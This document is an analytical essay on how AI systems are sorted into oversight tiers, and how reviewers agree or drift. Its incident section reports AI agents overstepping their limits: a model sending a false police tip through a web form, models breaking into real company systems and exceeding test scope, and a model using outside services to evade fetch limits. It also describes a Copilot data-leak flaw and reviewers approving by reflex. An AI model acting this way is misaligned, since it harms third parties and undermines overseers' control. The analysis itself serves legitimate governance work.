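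The best-known case concerns a false tip to the police. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

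In the case covered by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude was an autonomous agent with live access to the web. The record does not support describing it as a system for reading web pages that unexpectedly acted. According to the article's account of Anthropic's report, the company had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out sending forms, and the police form fell into that gap. A scheme based on interaction mode would have correctly put Claude in the top tier. A threshold based on capability might have put it lower, since the model involved, Haiku, is among Anthropic's less powerful models.

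The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was therefore slight, though it could have been serious if a detective had followed up an invented sighting. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and it told Philadelphia's police in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". A top oversight tier does little good if nobody reviews the agent's actions for ten weeks. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

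Context would have helped little before the test, because the pages were random and nobody could have known that one would belong to a murder inquiry. Limiting affordances was a simpler control, since software that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip whatever the page was about. An instruction not to do anything destructive leaves the model to judge what is destructive. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

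Four earlier incidents are closer to a true misclassification. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Any form filled in beforehand would have described a sealed test, so every key except capability would have been applied to a false description of the system. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

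The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its tests of Claude Mythos 5, although nobody had mislabelled the system. The institute deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers knew the model had internet access but misjudged how it would behave.

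| Case | Access the testers intended | What happened | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Live web, with several kinds of action forbidden | Sent a form that no instruction ruled out | The restrictions |
| Four break-ins during tests | None outside a simulation | Reached real systems through an accidental connection | The record of affordances |
| UK institute's tests | Live internet | Exceeded the scope in 9 of 43 runs | The expectation of how the model would behave |
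| Limits on fetching pages | Reading web pages within set limits | Used outside services to get round the limits | The assumption that the limits would hold |

Only the last row comes close to showing a read-only tool doing more than its label allows, and even there Claude was fetching pages, which is a form of reading. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, which also amounted to retrieval. A tier based on whether a system reads or writes would assign this case light oversight, although the model had no permission to read the data.

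Anthropic's search for the break-ins also provides a count of the runs in which nothing happened, which most other cases lack. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. This scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger collection includes many runs unrelated to hacking. Neither rate would apply to a customer's agent, which works on other tasks and usually has its safeguards on.

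### A retrieval assistant that exposed data

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails and files and answers questions about them. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could have made it leak internal information without any action by the user. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it that June. It said no customers had been affected.

A second fault did affect customers. In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that for some weeks Copilot had summarised emails marked confidential, even where an organisation had set its controls to keep the assistant away from them. The company said nobody had seen information they lacked permission to see. If so, the contents of protected emails reached an AI system but no unauthorised person.

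Copilot's search function is one of the clearest examples of a read-only system, so a scheme based on interaction mode would put it in the lightest tier. Meta's Rule of Two does better, though it depends on the reviewer knowing what the system can do. Copilot read emails from strangers and had access to private data, which are two of the rule's three properties. If it could also send information out, it had all three and should not have run without supervision. But a reviewer before June 2025 would probably have marked the third property "no", because the product had no feature for sending anything. The outward channel was a flaw that appeared on no list of tools.

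### Tiers that were too heavy

Errors that overstate a system's risk attract less attention because the harm they cause doesn't make news. They cause delays, add expense and keep useful products from being released.

US hospitals depend on what the FDA calls medical device data systems, software that transfers, stores, converts and displays readings from medical devices without controlling the devices or interpreting the data. US law places any new type of device in Class III, the highest of three classes, unless the agency decides otherwise. A program that copied blood pressure readings into a database was therefore formally in the same class as a new heart valve and needed the same approval before sale.

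In February 2011 the FDA moved these systems to Class I, the lowest. In 2015 it announced that it would not enforce even the Class I requirements, because the risk was so low. Congress removed most such software from the definition of a medical device in December 2016. These programs are not AI, but the case is unusually clear because the regulator itself concluded that the original tier, assigned by default because the systems were new, was too heavy.

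Classifying these data systems by interaction mode would have given the right answer, since they only transfer and display data and their risk is in fact low. It would have worked because the FDA's definition already excludes systems for active patient monitoring, where classifying by mode fails because staff depend on the display to act in time. A sepsis alarm, for example, would be excluded even though it too only displays information.

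Basing controls on capability can also make them excessive. Anthropic's original blocks on biology queries to Claude Fable 5, since loosened, applied to a student's question about cell division much as they did to a question about a dangerous virus, because the same model answered both. The company may have been right to start with strict controls while it was unsure what the model could do, but they were stricter than the risk required for most of the people asking.

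### The cases against the four keys

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of the tier each key would have suggested before the outcome was known. A light tier would have been right for the last two cases and a heavier one for the others.

| Case | Mode | Capability | Affordances | Context | Where hindsight helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA's credit score | Light | Light | Light | Heavy | Context, slightly: lending was plainly important, but the extent of lenders' reliance came out in court |
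| Epic's sepsis warning | Light | Light | Light | Heavy | Hardly at all for the tier; the miss rate needed an outside test |
| Cigna's claims tool | Light | Light | Light | Heavy | Context, a good deal: the speed of review came from internal documents |
| School weapons detector | Light | Light | Light | Heavy | Context, slightly: an armed response was foreseeable |
| Character.AI | Middle | Middle | Light | Heavy | Context, a good deal: few schemes treated companionship as a risk before the deaths |
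| False police tip | Heavy | Light | Heavy | Unclear | Affordances, slightly: sending a form seems riskier once one has reached the police |
| Break-ins during tests | Heavy | Heavy | Light on paper | Light on paper | Affordances, greatly: nobody knew of the connection |
| Copilot's flaw | Light | Middle | Middle on paper | Middle | Affordances, greatly: the third property was an unknown flaw |
| Medical device data systems | Light | Light | Light | Light | All keys, slightly: the FDA had years of experience by 2011 |
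| Fable 5 and biology students | Middle | Heavy | Light | Light | Context, slightly: the company could loosen its controls after seeing how people used the model |

Context matches the outcome most often, and mode matches it in only three cases. This is weak evidence against mode, because most of these cases became known as examples of advice or conversation that did unexpected harm. Mode would match the outcome much more often in a collection of trading failures and deleted databases. Knight Capital's trading software, for example, would be in the top tier if classified by mode.

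Hindsight also favors context most, because context is the most flexible criterion for assigning tiers. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to describe the Florida case as a vulnerable minor using an intimate product for months without supervision, which any sensible scheme would put in a heavy tier. In 2023 a reviewer would have seen an entertainment app with a minimum age and a disclaimer. Hindsight favors mode least, since whether a system reads, talks or acts was usually as clear before the harm as after it. This is an advantage of tiering by mode, even where it produced the wrong tier.

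A fairer comparison would give reviewers only documents from before each system's launch, include similar systems that never caused trouble, and ask them to assign each system a tier under each key. A heavy rating for Character.AI would be weak evidence in favor of a key that also rated every harmless story-writing app heavy. SCHUFA's contracts, Epic's sales material and Cigna's procedures all predate the disputes, so researchers could run this test wherever companies or courts release them.

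## Do people assign the same tier, and does it stay true?

Asking reviewers to rate old systems from pre-launch documents would work only if reviewers with the same documents chose the same tier. Schemes in daily use need the same consistency, because equally risky systems get different controls if the tier depends on who fills in the form. The tier also has to remain correct after launch, when the software and the people around it may change.

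### Agreement between assessors

Two assessors can agree often by luck, especially if most systems belong in one tier. If each puts 95% of systems in the lowest tier without reading the forms, they will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each assessor uses each tier. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the careless assessors would score about 0.

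*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers 695 incidents, and two of its researchers separately rated autonomy as low or high in 139 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.95. If those 139 incidents split between low and high in the same proportion as all 695, chance would produce about 55% agreement, and a kappa of 0.95 would mean the two researchers disagreed on only three incidents.

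This is close to a best case, because the same two people had developed the codebook over more than sixteen rounds of revision and could read how each event had ended. An employee who registers a new assistant has to apply someone else's definitions and predict how colleagues will use it.

Wang and colleagues also used a coarse scale with only two levels, because incident reports rarely describe details such as approval requirements consistently enough for finer ratings. An agent whose user approves the plan before it starts and an agent whose user only sees a summary afterwards are both rated as high autonomy, although only the first user could have stopped the agent in time. A five-level scheme would separate these cases, but raters would probably agree less often.

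For tiers based on use, the available evidence is mostly about how often assessors could not decide. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, which promotes AI in European industry, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classified 106 business systems under the drafts of the EU AI Act. These are five of the ten business functions it covered:

| Business function | Systems | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
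|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| IT and security | 11 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 11 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Marketing and sales | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten functions | 106 | 19 (18%) | 42 (40%) | 44 (42%) |

The remaining system, in IT and security, was possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the unclear cases are high-risk.

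Some of the doubt came from single words. The drafts covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, but did not explain how allocating a task differs from recommending one. Other doubts were about where a system ends. Software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is often separate from the machine, so it was unclear whether it could be a safety component. It was also unclear whether a company legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the authorities.

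The appliedAI Initiative expected companies to treat doubtful cases as high-risk to be safe. Its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of these cases could belong in the lower category. Companies and officials might therefore have classified the same cases differently.

The 40% of cases that were unclear can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.95, because two assessors may agree that a case is unclear. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, some of the doubt came from thin descriptions rather than the law, and the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption could settle some cases, but it also requires assessors to judge how much a system influences a decision.

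*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026) later applied the final Act to 628 German startups. A language model classified 2,451 uses described on websites and in product materials, and legal experts reviewed the results. Each startup received the category of its riskiest use. The researchers could not classify 69 startups (11%) because the descriptions were incomplete or the category depended on technical details or the deployment context. Of the other 559, about 25% were high-risk, 26% had transparency duties and 48% were low-risk.

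The drop from 40% to 11% may partly reflect a clearer law, but the two studies counted different things. A startup with one clearly high-risk use can be classified even if its other uses are doubtful. A language model may also give a definite answer where a lawyer would hesitate. The appliedAI Institute for Europe acknowledges that the model and the human reviewers may both have made mistakes.

Both studies predate the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which make the provider's stated purpose decisive. Assessors who read the same product documents should now agree more often, if the documents are specific. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* calls intended purpose an "often underdeveloped" concept.

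### One chatbot, two autonomy ratings

People who share a codebook may agree almost perfectly, but another codebook could still give different ratings. The study of 695 incidents and *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, use different questions to rate autonomy.

Wang and colleagues rate a companion chatbot as low in autonomy because its user takes part in every exchange. They rate an agent that leads the work as high in autonomy, even if the user approves its proposals.

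*Whose Risks Count?* instead assigns the level by who else could have stopped the harm, because it never counts the person harmed as the human in the loop. If a chatbot's unreviewed reply harms its reader, the system is therefore out of the loop, the highest of the OECD's levels. An organisation counts as in the loop only if a person reviews each case, so an automatic threshold does not qualify.

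Applied to the same events, the two sets of rules give these ratings:

| Event | Wang and colleagues | *Whose Risks Count?* |
|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot's reply harms the person talking to it | Low | Out of the loop (highest) |
| An agent works through a company's complaints, and a manager approves a wrong refusal that harms a customer | High | In the loop (second lowest) |
| A coding agent deletes a live database and its backups in nine seconds | High | Out of the loop (highest) |

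The teams rank the chatbot and the complaints agent in opposite orders. Each team could apply its own rules perfectly and still get this result, so poor coder training would not be the cause.

The choice of definition could change what incident records appear to show. Of the 695 incidents, 453 (65%) involved low autonomy. Suppose 200 of those were replies that harmed their readers and that no one else had reviewed. Reclassifying these as high autonomy would cut the low-autonomy share to 36%.

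Both definitions are valid. Wang and colleagues measure how much an agent does between a user's contributions, which helps in deciding how often a coding agent should stop and ask. The rule in *Whose Risks Count?* is closer to q, the chance that a fault takes effect uncorrected. Researchers testing a tier scheme on incident data need to check that the scheme and the data use the same definition. Otherwise they may count harm from companion chatbots as evidence about low-autonomy systems when the scheme rates those chatbots as high autonomy.

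### Tiers that depend on what reviewers do

A label can also become wrong because the system it describes changes. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for banks and other financial firms that is meant to address this. Each agent would have a profile listing its autonomy tier, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The tier applies to the deployment, so a vendor's certificate cannot determine it.

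| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, and cannot act | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, who is involved throughout |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, who is involved throughout |
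| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a set trigger | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system, which moves to a tested safe state |

Another label, U, means the firm has not specified the agent's limits or what happens when it fails. The firm must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

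Hsu and colleagues do not treat the tiers as a ranking of risk. They think a well-built T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable. They also consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky, judged only by its actions, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But they add that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

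The boundary between T2 and T3 depends on how reviewers behave. An agent with an approval button is in T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If it shows that they consistently accept proposals by reflex, the deployment is in T3, whatever the software settings are. The OECD's scale has no such test of reviewers' behaviour.

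Moving such an agent to T3 may still understate the problem. The developer of a T3 agent should have built it to ask for help at certain points. An agent designed for T2 may have no such triggers, because a reviewer was supposed to check everything. If the reviewer stops reading, nobody is looking for mistakes and nothing prompts the agent to ask for help. U might then describe the deployment better than T3.

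Nobody yet knows how consistently people would assign these tiers. Hsu and colleagues plan to have institutions classify the same example deployments, and they list agreement between reviewers as an open research question. They also have not set a threshold for reflexive approval, so one bank might count approvals made in under three seconds as reflexive, while another counts those made in under thirty.

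### How one assistant's label becomes wrong

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an assistant that searches and summarises customers' files. It is read-only, so it is in T0. In March the bank adds one tool that lets the assistant change repayment dates in the loan system. The assistant now reads a customer's request, checks the account and prepares the change for an officer to approve. Its interaction mode is now autonomous, which puts it in T2.

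The figures in this example are invented. The assistant prepares 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 are wrong. At first the officers read each one and catch 80% of the mistakes, so 4 take effect. By September they have seen hundreds of correct proposals and approve most of them within two seconds. They now catch only 10% of the mistakes, so 18 take effect.

| Period | Interaction mode | Tier | Wrong changes that take effect each month |
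|---|---|---|---|
| Before March | Read-only | T0 | None, because the assistant cannot make changes |
| From March | Autonomous | T2 | 4 |
| From September | Autonomous | T3 | 18 |

If the bank classified the assistant only at launch, the bank's records would still list it as "read-only" in September. Reclassifying it in March would correct the mode, but its mode would stay the same after the later change, which made wrong entries 4.5 times as common. A tier based on use might not reflect either change, since the assistant has helped loan officers all along.

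In Anthropic's usage logs, experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, and an inspector can see that setting. But the loan officers never changed a setting, and the log still records a human approval for every entry.

### Reassessment after a change

Hsu and colleagues would cancel a profile after changes such as a more consequential kind of action, a new field of use, the loss of a critical control, or a model update that could change the agent's behaviour. Software could find some of these changes by comparing the firm's documents with the actual settings. If a policy specified read-only access but the assistant's login could write, the profile would record the conflict. The bank would probably discover the new tool this way, but not its officers' inattention.

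An expiry date would give the bank another chance to look at the officers' behaviour. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, a profile lasts at most a month. BNY, a large US bank, reports more than 125 live uses of AI on its internal platform, so monthly renewal would mean at least 1,500 assessments a year. If each took half a day, they would occupy more than three full-time employees. Many agents also share a platform, and a material change to it would cancel all their profiles at once. Automation could reduce this work, but an automatic renewal that checked only settings would again miss the officers' behaviour.

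Owners could avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into small updates or describing a new tool as a bug fix. The cost of compliance may give them a strong reason to do so. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. It advises startups to repeat the classification as their products and deployment contexts change, but those startups would also pay any compliance costs that follow from the new classification.

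### A separate tier for each action

The bank could instead rate searching, summarising and changing dates separately, much as Liu and Liu's clinical gradient rates each task in a workflow. The new tool would then get its own tier, and the controls on search would stay the same. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, and each profile lists which classes the agent may and may not use. They do not, however, give every action its own autonomy tier.

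More ratings take more work and give assessors more chances to disagree. If two assessors agree on each of twelve ratings 98% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all twelve only about 78% of the time. Hsu and colleagues also expect borderline actions to take up committee time.

Developers could game this approach by splitting a dangerous action into steps that look harmless. One agent might look up an account, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues would therefore also rate what the agents can do together. Developers could also call a payment a "draft" because a person still has to click once. The action class would then look harmless, and only the approval log could show whether the person checked anything before clicking.

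### Tiers set from logs

Of the three remedies, only approval logs would reveal the change in the loan officers' behaviour. They are not available before launch, so the bank would have to start with a provisional tier. They are also as ambiguous as doctors' override rates, since officers may reject nothing simply because the proposals are correct.

Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with planted mistakes, as a hospital could test its doctors. Suppose the bank planted 20 a month and the officers caught 16. The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, at 95% confidence. A precise estimate would need many more tests, and the officers' habits might change again before the bank had run enough of them.

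The tests also monitor employees. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. Without these, officers may try to protect themselves instead of the bank's customers. They could wait thirty seconds before clicking, change a comma or occasionally reject a harmless proposal, and the log would look like evidence of careful review. Managers would also benefit if the agent stayed in T2.

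Planted mistakes are harder to game, because an officer has to find the mistake to pass. But a bank that wanted a good result could plant obvious ones, and officers might learn to recognise them. An outside assessor could choose the mistakes and keep them secret, but this would cost more. The bank could limit that cost by testing only approvals of actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.
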